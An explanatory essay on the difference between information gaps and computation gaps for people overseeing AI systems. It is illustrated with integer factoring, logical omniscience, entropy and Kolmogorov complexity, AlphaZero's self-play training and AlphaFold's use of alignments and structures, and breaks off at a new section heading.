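# Self-Play Systems and Data-Trained Models: What They Know from Computation, What They Know from Data, and What Their Overseers Lack

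## What is the difference between lacking information and lacking computation?

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, became stronger than any human at chess, shogi and Go by playing against copies of itself, with the rules of each game as its only outside input. AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and it learned to do this from shapes measured in laboratories and from gene sequences. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learned mainly by predicting the next word or piece of a word in an enormous quantity of human writing. All three use neural networks, which are long formulas with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly makes small changes to those numbers so that the network's outputs score better, whether the score comes from matching data or from winning games.

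The overseer of such a system is a person, or a weaker AI system acting for a person, who judges whether its answers are right. An overseer who cannot tell whether an answer is right may lack either information or computation. Someone has an **information gap** when no amount of computation on what they already have would settle the question. They have a **computation gap** when the answer follows from what they have, but working it out would take more computation than they can do.

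### A coin in a box and a 300-digit number

Suppose someone shakes a coin in a box and seals the lid. A computer of any size can only calculate that heads and tails are equally likely, but you can find out which it is in a second by opening the box.

Now suppose we have a 300-digit number that is the product of two primes of about 150 digits each, and we want to find the primes. (Some 300-digit numbers, such as a 1 followed by 299 zeros, are easy to factor.) We aren't missing any information, because the number completely determines its prime factors, and anyone with enough time and paper could find them by trying every possible divisor in turn. But there are up to 10<sup>150</sup> candidates to try, and the cleverer methods also take a lot of computation.

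Recent records show how much computation it takes to factor a large number. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number from an old public challenge. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, the job used a known algorithm and took about 4,900 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), which cost roughly $414,000. The same month Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the factors of RSA-896, which has about 270 digits. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* reported that this took some 30 GPU-years and was still the largest publicly verifiable result at the time of writing. Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) estimates that a number of about 309 digits would take a single processor core 500,000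 to 1,000,000 years. The units differ, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but a 300-digit number of this kind is plainly just beyond what anyone has publicly factored.

None of this work produced a new fact about the world. Lu estimates that better engineering cut the cost of the main stage about tenfold, and Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* notes that quantum computers, once large enough, could factor far faster than any ordinary machine. So money, hardware and ingenuity can make up for a lack of computation, but we learn nothing more about the coin until somebody lifts the lid.

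We can tell the two apart by asking whether unlimited computation, with no new data, would close the overseer's knowledge gap. If it would, the overseer lacks computation. Otherwise, the overseer lacks information.

Whether an overseer lacks information or computation depends on what the overseer already knows as well as on the question. Suppose a camera had filmed the coin's last bounce before the lid closed, sharply enough to fix its speed and spin. The film and the laws of mechanics would then determine which face landed up, and the overseer would lack only the long calculation needed to work it out. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on reasoners that are part of the world they reason about, describes a larger case in which someone might know the true physics and the starting conditions but still work out the consequences only very roughly.

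The test is a severe idealisation, because no real overseer has unlimited computation. It sorts gaps by kind, not by size, so a sum that takes ten seconds and a search that would outlast the sun both count as computation gaps. Scott Aaronson (2011) objects to this sort of bluntness in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. He is a computer scientist who works on complexity theory, the study of how the time and memory needed for a problem grow with its size, and he calls the line between finite and infinite "serenely insensitive to distinctions that we actually care about". He estimates that perfect play on an ordinary chessboard would take about 10<sup>60</sup> steps, which is finite but far too many to carry out. It is much harder for a person at the board to find out whether White can force a win than to open the box with the coin.

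The idealisation is still useful because it shows what kind of help could work in principle. No amount of new data about the world will reveal a number's factors unless it comes from someone who has already found them.

### Why ordinary accounts of knowledge blur the two

Logicians usually model knowledge with possible worlds. In this model, a person knows a statement if it is true in every world that their information leaves open. The model correctly implies that the person does not know which side the coin shows, because it shows heads in some of those worlds and tails in others. But the factors of the 300-digit number are the same in every possible world, so the model wrongly implies that anyone who has the number already knows its factors.

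This is the problem of **logical omniscience**, the assumption that a knower knows all the consequences of what they know. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces it to a 1962 book by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. Probability theory has the same problem, because a reasoner can hold fully coherent probabilities only after working out every logical relation between the statements in question. *Logical Induction* (2016) dates this observation back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. Because such theories assume that all the computation has already been done, the only gaps they allow are gaps in information.

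The traditional model of knowledge is an awkward starting point for a theory of oversight. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) applies the logic of knowledge to people who work with automated machinery, and finds that the traditional model assumes they know far more than anyone could expect them to. An overseer who fit that model would never need help with a chess position, because they would know the rules and therefore everything that follows from them.

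*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares four repairs. One is "algorithmic knowledge", which says that a person knows a statement if the procedure they actually use returns "yes" when given that statement. Aaronson's own proposal is similar. He takes an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can quickly work out whether 43 × 37 = 1591 but cannot quickly find the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. The puzzle is whether such a person knows the factors.

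Aaronson replies that we should ask which families of questions a person can answer in a reasonable time, instead of asking about single facts. Multiplication is one such family. The grade-school method multiplies two *n*-digit numbers in about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, so 300-digit numbers take about 90,000 small operations, which a computer can do almost instantly. Factoring is another family, and the time for the best known ordinary method grows roughly like 2 to the power of the cube root of *n*. (This formula shows only the trend, because it leaves out constants and smaller terms that greatly affect the time at 300 digits.) A person can therefore, without contradiction, have a fast method for multiplying and none for factoring.

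A technical result lends some support to the move. In 1965 Alan Cobham wrote a short list of axioms for "efficiently computable". For example, addition and multiplication qualify, and so does feeding the output of one efficient procedure into another. The problems that qualify under these axioms are exactly those a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. So one can idealise a reasoner quite heavily, by granting them everything that follows from the axioms, and there will still be problems they can't compute.

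Aaronson also describes where his proposal fails. One question can belong to several families of questions, some easier than others. Deciding whether 432,150 is composite (not prime) looks like work when treated as a case of testing large numbers, but it is trivial for someone who notices the final zero. What a person can answer therefore depends partly on what they notice, and a well-chosen hint can close a computation gap without telling them anything that did not already follow from what they had. The 8 × 8 chessboard raises a harder objection, because results about how the required computation grows with board size strictly imply nothing about that one board. Aaronson answers that such results have usually been a good guide to particular cases, which is an appeal to experience and not a proof. He concludes that complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience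 in general.

### Two measures of information

**Shannon entropy**, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, measures how uncertain a source of messages is before a message arrives. An outcome with probability *P* counts for log<sub>2</sub>(1/*P*) bits, so rare outcomes count for more, and the entropy is the average over all the outcomes:

*H* = Σ *P* · log<sub>2</sub>(1/*P*)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because most tosses turn out as expected.

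**Kolmogorov complexity** measures a single object and doesn't involve probabilities. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs the object and stops, however long the program takes to run. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) uses the digits of pi as an example. They look patternless, but a short program can print any number of them, so the Kolmogorov complexity of a million digits of pi is only the length of a few lines of code, plus the instruction to stop at a million. A million coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than one that lists every flip, which takes about a million bits. This is because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. The chance that some program is more than 20 bits shorter than the plain list is below one in a million.

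The choice of programming language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, which becomes negligible for long strings. If a computable random process produces the data, Grünwald and Vitányi explain, entropy is roughly the average Kolmogorov complexity. But the two measures can differ for single objects. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the example of a source that can send only two messages, which has at most 1 bit of entropy even if each message is an encyclopaedia.

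Both measures give the same results as the unlimited-computation test. For someone who has only the closed boxes, the faces of a million sealed coins have an entropy of a million bits, and the shortest program that prints them is almost certainly about that long. For someone who has the 300-digit number, its factors have zero entropy, since there is only one possible answer. A program of a few lines can print them by trying each divisor in turn and stopping at the first that works. This program would never finish in practice, but neither measure counts running time.

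So neither measure registers a computation gap. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) attribute this failure to both measures assuming an observer with unlimited computation, and propose replacements for observers with a fixed amount of computation.

Kolmogorov complexity is also an awkward case for the test. A string determines its own Kolmogorov complexity, so no data are missing, but no program can compute that complexity for every string. A search can find shorter and shorter programs that output the string, but in general there is no way to tell whether the latest is the shortest. Under the definition, some questions of this sort count as information gaps, even though there is nothing to measure. This problem doesn't arise in chess or factoring, because the number of cases to search is finite.

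### What an overseer does about each gap

Suppose an accountant is reviewing a tax return that an AI system prepared. The entries determine the year's total, so any doubt about the total is a computation gap. The accountant needs help with the reasoning, such as line-by-line working or a second program to add up the column. The return also claims a dinner on 14 March as a business expense, and the accountant can't work out from the file whether a client was there. This is an information gap, and the accountant needs evidence, such as a receipt with a name on it or a phone call to the client.

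Neither remedy fixes the other problem. More receipts won't help the accountant add up the column, and a good argument that the dinner was probably for business does harm if it makes the accountant more confident without providing better grounds. The same caution applies to methods that give an overseer arguments, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge.

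Someone who lacks the computation to find an answer can sometimes still check it quickly. Once Lu published a 130-digit factor of RSA-260, anyone could confirm it with one division, as Scientific American observed. No one knows a similarly quick way to check a claim that White can force a win at chess, because the claim covers every reply Black might make.

It is not always obvious whether an overseer lacks information or computation. Cryptographers use pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret string, called the seed, into a much longer one. Finzi and colleagues note that an observer who lacks the seed and has only a realistic amount of time cannot distinguish a strong generator's output from true randomness. (Nobody has proved that such generators exist, though modern cryptography depends on the belief that they do.) An overseer with a long stretch of that output would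 naturally conclude that the rest is random and can be learned only by waiting for it. With unlimited computation, they could run the generator on every possible seed, find the one that reproduces what they have, and read off the rest. It is just as serious a mistake to keep analyzing data that doesn't contain the answer.

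## How much of what AlphaZero knows was already settled by the rules?

DeepMind published a list of everything about chess, shogi and Go that it built into AlphaZero. We can use this list to examine how much of the program's skill followed from the rules and how much needed data.

### The training loop

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, describe it, the network takes a board position *s* and gives two outputs:

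(**p**, *v*) = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. The first output, **p**, is the **policy**, a list of probabilities with one entry for each possible move. The second, *v*, is the **value**, a number from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win) that estimates how the game will end for the player about to move. Training starts from random θ, so both outputs are useless at first.

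The search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses the network to look ahead. It builds a tree of positions that could arise from the current one, and it grows the tree through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree, always taking the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. *U* is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had little attention. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the formula for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor:

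*U* = *k* · *P* · √(Σ*N*) / (1 + *N*)

*P* is the probability the policy assigns to the move, *N* is the number of simulations that have already taken it, Σ*N* is the total for all moves from that position, and *k* is a constant. When a simulation reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the program runs the network on it once, adds it to the tree, and averages its value into the *Q* of every move on the path. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move during training. The shares of simulations that went through each available move form a new list of probabilities, **π**.

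The program then picks a move at random in proportion to **π**, does the same for the other side, and carries on until the game is over. A little added noise makes sure that it sometimes tries unlikely moves. At the end, the rules give the result *z*, which is +1, 0 or −1. Every position in the game now has a **π** and a *z* attached to it, and training adjusts θ to make this quantity, the loss, smaller:

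*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises bad predictions of the result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If the network had given it 0.9, the term would be 0.01.

The second term penalises a policy that differs from the search. Suppose there are two legal moves, and the search gives them 70% and 30% of its simulations while the policy assigns them probabilities of 40% and 60%. The term is then about 0.79, and would fall to its minimum of 0.61 if the policy also assigned 70% and 30%.

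The third term is the sum of the squares of the numbers in θ, multiplied by a small constant (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero). It keeps those numbers from growing large, which makes the network less likely to fit chance features of particular games.

The loop works because the search usually picks much stronger moves than the policy would alone. Training the policy to match **π** lets the network produce in a single pass what previously took hundreds of simulations, and the next round of search starts from that better guess. Nobody has to supply the right moves. The only outside feedback is the result of each finished game, which the program works out from the rules.

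AlphaGo Zero's strength depends heavily on the search it runs at every move, because some of its skill is not stored in its network. Silver and Schrittwieser's team rated the final version on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. It scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when it just played the move its network's policy rated highest.

### What came from outside

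In an earlier version of the AlphaZero paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, list all the knowledge of the games that they built in:

- the complete rules, which the search uses to generate positions, to recognise the end of a game and to score it
- the grid layout of the board, and a way of encoding moves and special conditions such as castling rights and repeated positions
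- the typical number of legal moves in each game, which sets the amount of noise
- a maximum length, after which a chess or shogi game counts as a draw.

AlphaZero also depended on things that aren't specific to any game. People chose the network's design, which came from image recognition, and settings such as how far each training step moves θ. A random seed fixed the starting values of θ. DeepMind had automatically tuned the search settings for AlphaGo Zero, which played Go, and reused them for all three games.

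The evidence suggests that very little chess knowledge slipped in through these choices. Silver and Hubert's team also tried a plainer encoding of moves in chess and shogi and got almost the same final result, with slightly slower training. Repeated runs from different starting points reached similar strength. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether simple formulas could recover human concepts, such as king safety, from the chess network's internal activity. The formulas recovered many of them, although the network had not trained on any human games, and the concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run. This shows that the activity correlates with the concepts, but not that the network uses them to choose moves. The design of the network also seems replaceable. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's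 *Leela Chess Zero*, a public project that follows AlphaZero's method switched in 2022 to transformers, the type of network behind language models.

AlphaZero also needed computation. In the 2017 runs, 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, generated the games and another 64 trained the network.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours |
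| Go | 21 million | 34 hours |

AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours on 5,000 chips, equivalent to about five years on one. The version in DeepMind's final paper then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program with an evaluation formula that experts had refined by hand. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It could do this while examining about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, because much of the work that Stockfish does during a game had already been done in training AlphaZero's network.

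The rules, the training code and the seed would all fit in a short program, so AlphaZero's network contains almost no information by the classical measures, which is puzzling.

### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. It had learned from self-play and from 30 million positions in expert human games, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. After 36 hours of training, it overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that version 100–0.

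AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the version that beat Lee is weaker evidence about the value of human games than it seems, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues measured the network's effect separately by training old and new designs on the same games. A newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the separate policy and value networks added about 600 more. Together, these gains are close to the roughly 1,450-point gap between the final AlphaGo Zero and the version that beat Lee.

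Two other comparisons are fairer. One is with AlphaGo Master, which used the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started its training on human games and kept some hand-made Go features. Master had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, beat it 89–11. The human games evidently gave Master no lasting advantage, although we can't tell from a match between two programs whether they did harm.

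DeepMind also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design only to imitate human players, using amateur games from an online server. On a separate set of professional games, it predicted 54.3% of the moves correctly. The self-play network predicted 49.0% after three days of training, but the self-play program was the better player and needed less than 24 hours of training to beat the imitator.

The same experiment compared how well the networks predicted the winners of the professional games, but the paper contradicts itself on the result. According to its text, the human-trained network did better, yet its results table gives that network a larger average squared error, 0.207 against 0.177. If the table is right, the self-play network was worse at predicting a professional's next move but better at predicting the winner, which is what we'd expect if the rules largely settle who is ahead and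 only partly settle which move a professional will play. The comparison is a little unfair to the human-trained network, though, because the team gave game results only a hundredth of the usual weight when training it.

AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people knew about Go. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", chases in which one side captures a line of stones that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training. Through self-play, it worked out many of the same consequences of the rules that people had found over centuries of play.

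### Reproductions outside DeepMind

If AlphaGo Zero's skill came from the rules and computation, anyone with enough computers should be able to recreate it. The open-source project Leela Zero set out to do so on volunteers' computers, after estimating that it would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware. Facebook's ELF OpenGo used 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks, and *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that it beat professional players.

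Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained KataGo from random play for 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors, generating 4.2 million games. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo with equal search effort, after using about a fiftieth of the computation to train.

KataGo got some help that AlphaZero didn't. Wu's program gives the network inputs that mark which stones are close to capture and which ones a ladder would catch, and it trains the network to predict who will own each point on the board as well as who will win. When he removed the Go-specific inputs and a couple of minor shortcuts, a short training run took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength. None of this counts as outside information here, because a computer can work out every one of those facts from the board and the rules. Wu used his knowledge of Go to choose which facts were worth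 working out, and this saved computation.

Leela Zero also sometimes trained on games from ELF OpenGo's networks, so it wasn't a fully independent reproduction. But those games came from self-play too, so they added no human moves.

### Chess with altered rules

Chess may still be a special case, because it is so well studied and the developers could tell when their program was going wrong. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) removed that safeguard by changing the rules. They retrained AlphaZero from scratch on nine variants of chess, with the same settings each time. One variant bans castling. Another, called Torpedo, lets pawns advance two squares from anywhere on the board, and a third lets players capture their own pieces. Most of these ideas were old, but there was no body of expert games to learn from.

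Each network learned a style that suited its rules. For example, in the variant where pawns move only one square at a time, a knight can safely go to a square at the edge of the board that would be risky in ordinary chess, where a pawn could then advance two squares and attack two knights at once. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik helped judge the quality of play.

The team also had each network play itself 10,000 times at one second per move and 1,000 times at one minute per move. With the longer thinking time, White's average score, counting a draw as half a point, fell from 51.8% to 50.8% in ordinary chess and from 56.8% to 54.0% in Torpedo. Draws also became more common in every variant. The researchers take this as a sign that perfect play might lead to a draw in all of them.

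Tomašev and colleagues couldn't say exactly how strong these programs were, because there were no champions or rival programs to test them against. They argue that the rule changes are small enough for the programs to be about as strong as in ordinary chess, which is plausible but untested. The experiment does establish that AlphaZero can develop detailed, usable strategy for a game with almost no human history.

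### Why the rules are enough

Chess, shogi and Go have three properties that explain these results. They are two-player **zero-sum** games, which means that whatever one player gains, the other loses. They have **perfect information**, which means that both players can see everything. Every game also ends, given limits on repetition and length like those AlphaZero trained with.

Any game like this has a correct value for every position, and we can find it by **backward induction**, which means starting at the end and working back. If the game is over in position *s*, its value *V*(*s*) is simply the result for the player to move. Otherwise,

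*V*(*s*) = the largest −*V*(*s*′) over all positions *s*′ that one move can reach

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and what is good for the opponent is bad for you.

In one simple game, two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. If no stones are left, the player to move has lost, so the value is −1. With one or two stones left, the player can take them all, so the value is +1. With three, either move leaves one or two stones, and the opponent wins, so the value is −1. The same reasoning shows that the player to move loses exactly when the number of stones is a multiple of three. We can work this out from the rules without seeing anyone play, and recorded games could not change the answer.

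Programmers have done the same calculation for chess endings with up to seven pieces on the board, counting the kings. The full games have far too many positions for this. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number at about 10<sup>47</sup> for chess and 10<sup>71</sup> for shogi, and Go has around 10<sup>170</sup>. Someone who knows the rules of chess but can't tell whether a position is winning therefore has a computation gap.

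AlphaZero's training loop has a structure similar to backward induction. The value output is trained to predict a game's final result from positions slightly before the end, and search uses those predictions to evaluate earlier positions. Unlike backward induction, this process doesn't guarantee correct estimates everywhere. KataGo's later networks trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), and other programs could still beat them by exploiting their mistakes.

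Backward induction also explains why it doesn't matter that AlphaZero trained only against itself. A player who always chooses the move with the best value gets at least that value against any opponent. From a winning position, for example, that player wins whatever the opponent does. So perfect play in this kind of game requires no information about the opponent.

### Learning the rules by playing

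All of this assumes the program has the rules. Someone who has never heard of chess can't deduce how a knight moves, so they have an information gap.

MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that DeepMind described in 2019, searches without access to the rules, using a substitute for them that it learns from experience. One part of its network turns the current position into an internal code. A second part takes that code and a proposed move, and predicts the code for the next position along with any reward. A third part gives a policy and a value, as in AlphaZero. MuZero can look many moves ahead by applying the second part repeatedly. Training requires only that the codes lead to accurate predictions of rewards, values and search results, so they need not describe the board.

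The method worked on Atari video games as well as board games, and Tomašev and colleagues note that it kept AlphaZero's level of performance in chess. But MuZero still needs a working game to train on. During training, another program has to carry out its moves, return the next position, and report the result. That program also supplies the legal moves for the current position, but not for the positions MuZero predicts as it plans ahead. The rules still come from outside, but MuZero receives them piecemeal through these responses instead of as a complete statement at the start.

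A system that has to learn the rules through play is an intermediate case because it lacks both information and calculation. Early on, it lacks information about how the game works. After enough play has revealed the rules, what remains is mostly the calculation that AlphaZero faced from the beginning. The change is gradual, and a rule that applies only in very rare positions could stay unknown for a long time. More search inside the learned model would not reveal such a rule, because the model contains only what earlier play has taught it.

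### What the rules leave open

Suppose two people walk towards each other in a narrow corridor, and each must step left or right. If both step to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass and each gets 1 point. Otherwise they collide and get nothing.

| | Other steps left | Other steps right |
|---|---|---|
| **You step left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **You step right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

There are two equally good solutions, and each is an **equilibrium**, meaning that neither person would gain by changing their choice alone. Now train a program by self-play. If it steps left with probability *q*, and so does its copy, its average score is

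*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

This is 0.5 when *q* is one half, 0.52 when *q* is 0.6, and 1 when *q* is 0 or 1. Any small lean in either direction improves the score and so tends to grow. Training will end with a program that always steps left or always steps right, depending on the random start.

Each program gets a perfect score when paired with itself, but programs from separate training runs match only about half the time, for an average score of 0.5. More training can't help, because swapping "left" and "right" throughout the rules leaves the game unchanged, so no calculation from the rules could favour one side. Each program lacks one bit of information, which it could get by watching the other pass someone else.

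Not every coordination problem is like this. In an example adapted from Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, two players who can't communicate must each pull one of ten identical-looking levers, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Ordinary self-play tends to settle on one of the nine, since they are worth more. Two separately trained programs will then match about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. But a player who thinks about meeting a stranger will see that only the tenth lever stands out, and two such players will score 0.9 every time. The programs' failure was therefore a computation gap, because self-play had trained them to work out how to match themselves rather than a stranger.

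Hu and colleagues studied the same difficulty in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have a limited number of hints to give each other. Programs that train together can develop private codes, so that a hint about one colour comes to mean "play your newest card". Hu and colleagues tested **zero-shot coordination**, or cooperation without practice together, by pairing programs from separate training runs. Programs that scored very well with their own partners did badly with the others. Randomly relabelling the colours for one partner during training stopped the programs from basing codes on arbitrary labels and improved their scores with unfamiliar partners, including people. But relabelling only removes conventions that break a symmetry of the game. It doesn't identify which of the remaining sensible conventions a particular group of people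 uses.

In Diplomacy, players compete as well as cooperate. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War, and they make progress mainly by supporting one another's moves. Backward induction no longer gives the guarantee it gives in two-player games, because the best strategy depends on whom the others choose to help. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes programs trained by self-play, with no human games, in a version of Diplomacy without conversation. The method reached superhuman strength in a two-player version. In the seven-player game, the program did poorly in games with programs that had learned from human play. The researchers concluded that Diplomacy has several incompatible equilibria, and that self-play alone may not be enough to play it well with people.

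Later work by members of the same group kept self-play but added a penalty for straying too far from a model of human play. A program trained this way did very well in a tournament against people. It seems that the human games supplied the expectations players share, and self-play improved the program's strategy within them. Human games had a different role in AlphaGo, where they gave the program a head start on answers it could have computed.

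Some questions about chess are about the people who play it. Backward induction may show that five moves all lead to a draw, but it can't show which of the five a tired club player is most likely to answer with a mistake. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a family of chess networks built to predict the moves people play. The networks are similar to AlphaZero's but were trained on online human games, with a separate version for each of several skill levels. Maia predicted human moves more accurately than Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero did, and each version tended to do best on players near the level it had trained on. Maia doesn't use tree search, because looking ahead made its predictions worse.

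AlphaGo Zero's results suggest how much of human play a program can predict without data from human games. After 40 days of self-play, the larger network matched 51.3% of professionals' moves, compared with 49.0% for the smaller one and 54.3% for the network trained on human games. Most of the successful predictions were therefore available from the rules alone, presumably because professionals often find the best move. The rules should help much less in predicting weaker players, who make more mistakes. For example, the rules of chess determine that a certain move loses a bishop, but finding out how often club players make that move requires looking at their games.

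## Did AlphaFold learn facts, or a shortcut for a calculation?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. Biochemists call each amino acid in the chain a residue. Once a cell has made the chain, the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do.

Physics seems to play the same role in folding as the rules do in chess. If the laws of physics fix how every chain folds, a large enough computer could work out all of AlphaFold's answers without any laboratory measurements. The measured shapes and gene sequences AlphaFold learned from may have supplied facts that no calculation could, or replaced a calculation too large for anyone to run. The answer is different for the shapes and the sequences.

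### What goes into a prediction

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe the second version of the system, AlphaFold 2. To predict a protein's shape, it uses:

- the protein's amino acid sequence
- an **alignment**, which is a table of sequences from related proteins, arranged so that matching residues share a column
- **templates**, which are the measured shapes of a few related proteins, if there are any.

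The program looks up the alignment and the templates separately for each protein. One of the databases it searches covers about 2.2 billion sequences, some from genetic material researchers collected from soil and seawater. So much of the information AlphaFold uses is never stored in its network.

Alignments help because residues that touch tend to evolve together. Suppose residues 12 and 80 press against each other in the folded protein. A mutation that makes residue 12 larger may spoil the fit, unless another mutation makes residue 80 smaller. The surviving versions of the protein tend to have both changes or neither. Columns 12 and 80 of the alignment then vary together, which suggests the two residues are close in space even though they are 68 places apart on the chain.

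The network keeps two tables. One starts as the alignment, and the other has an entry for the relative placement of every pair of residues. A stack of 48 blocks passes information back and forth between the tables. The design includes some geometry. For example, the distance from residue A to residue C can't be more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, so the network updates each pair's entry using the entries that link its two residues to a third. A final module starts with every residue at the same point and moves and turns each one into place. The whole network then runs up to three more times, with its previous output as an extra input. It returns the position of every atom except the hydrogens, and a reliability score for each part.

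DeepMind trained AlphaFold on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of laboratory-measured protein shapes. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, rebuilt the training set and counted about 132,000 distinct chains. Training adjusts the network to bring its predicted atom positions closer to the measured ones. It also hides parts of the alignment and trains the network to fill them in, which encourages it to learn how related sequences vary. The main run took about eleven days on 128 TPU cores.

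DeepMind then added a step called **self-distillation**. A trained network predicted shapes for 355,993 sequences, and the team kept the high-confidence ones. They trained a new network from scratch, taking 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the archive. The new network saw only parts of each protein and alignments with some sequences removed, so it couldn't simply copy the old network's answers. It was considerably more accurate than the old one.

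| Data | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Measured structures | About 132,000 distinct chains | Training |
| Predicted structures | Taken from 355,993 sequences | Training, in the self-distillation step |
| Largest sequence database | About 2.2 billion sequences | Alignments, in training and in use |

Self-distillation resembles self-play because the system makes its own training examples. But the rules of chess guarantee the result of every game AlphaZero plays, while the only check on AlphaFold's predictions is its own confidence in them. Self-distillation added no newly measured shapes, so the improvement must have come from the extra sequences and from more computation on what the archive already contained.

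In a blind contest in 2020, AlphaFold 2's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next-best entry's was 2.8 ångströms.

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and smaller molecules. Its published methods suggest that it trained on a similarly large number of measured structures, according to *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024). SimpleFold, a newer model from Apple, makes its predictions without alignments (*Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, 2026), so anything it has learned about related proteins must be stored in the network itself.

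### How much each input adds

AlphaFold 2 depends most on the alignment. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and that having more than about 100 adds little. They also repeated the contest predictions without two large databases of sequences from environmental samples. They scored the results by GDT, which runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of residues in the right place. Leaving out one database lowered the score by 0.4 points and leaving out the other lowered it by 0.7, but leaving out both lowered it by 6.1. Most proteins' scores barely changed, while a few fell by more than 20 points. The two databases evidently overlap, and a prediction gets worse only when neither supplies enough relatives of the protein.

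AlphaFold 2 usually fails without any alignment or template. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022) reports an average TM-score of 0.41 under these conditions on a standard set of proteins. TM-scores run from 0 to 1, and a score below about 0.5 usually means the overall shape is wrong.

Templates matter much less. Ahdritz and colleagues note that templates have little effect unless the alignment is missing or contains very few sequences, and three of AlphaFold 2's five standard networks don't use them.

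The alignment also affects how much work the network has to do. Jumper's team tracked how predictions develop by training extra modules to read off a shape after each of the network's 48 blocks. For a protein called LmrP, the network had the right shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging the pieces almost to the end. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who reviewed DeepMind's paper, speculates in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) that a rich alignment nearly determines the shape, while with a poor one the later layers must fold the protein using general knowledge of physics. He points out that AlphaFold gets much worse on proteins with poor alignments if it loses both the repeated passes and the module that works in three dimensions, as we'd expect if extra computation can partly make up for missing sequences.

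### The calculation that the data replace

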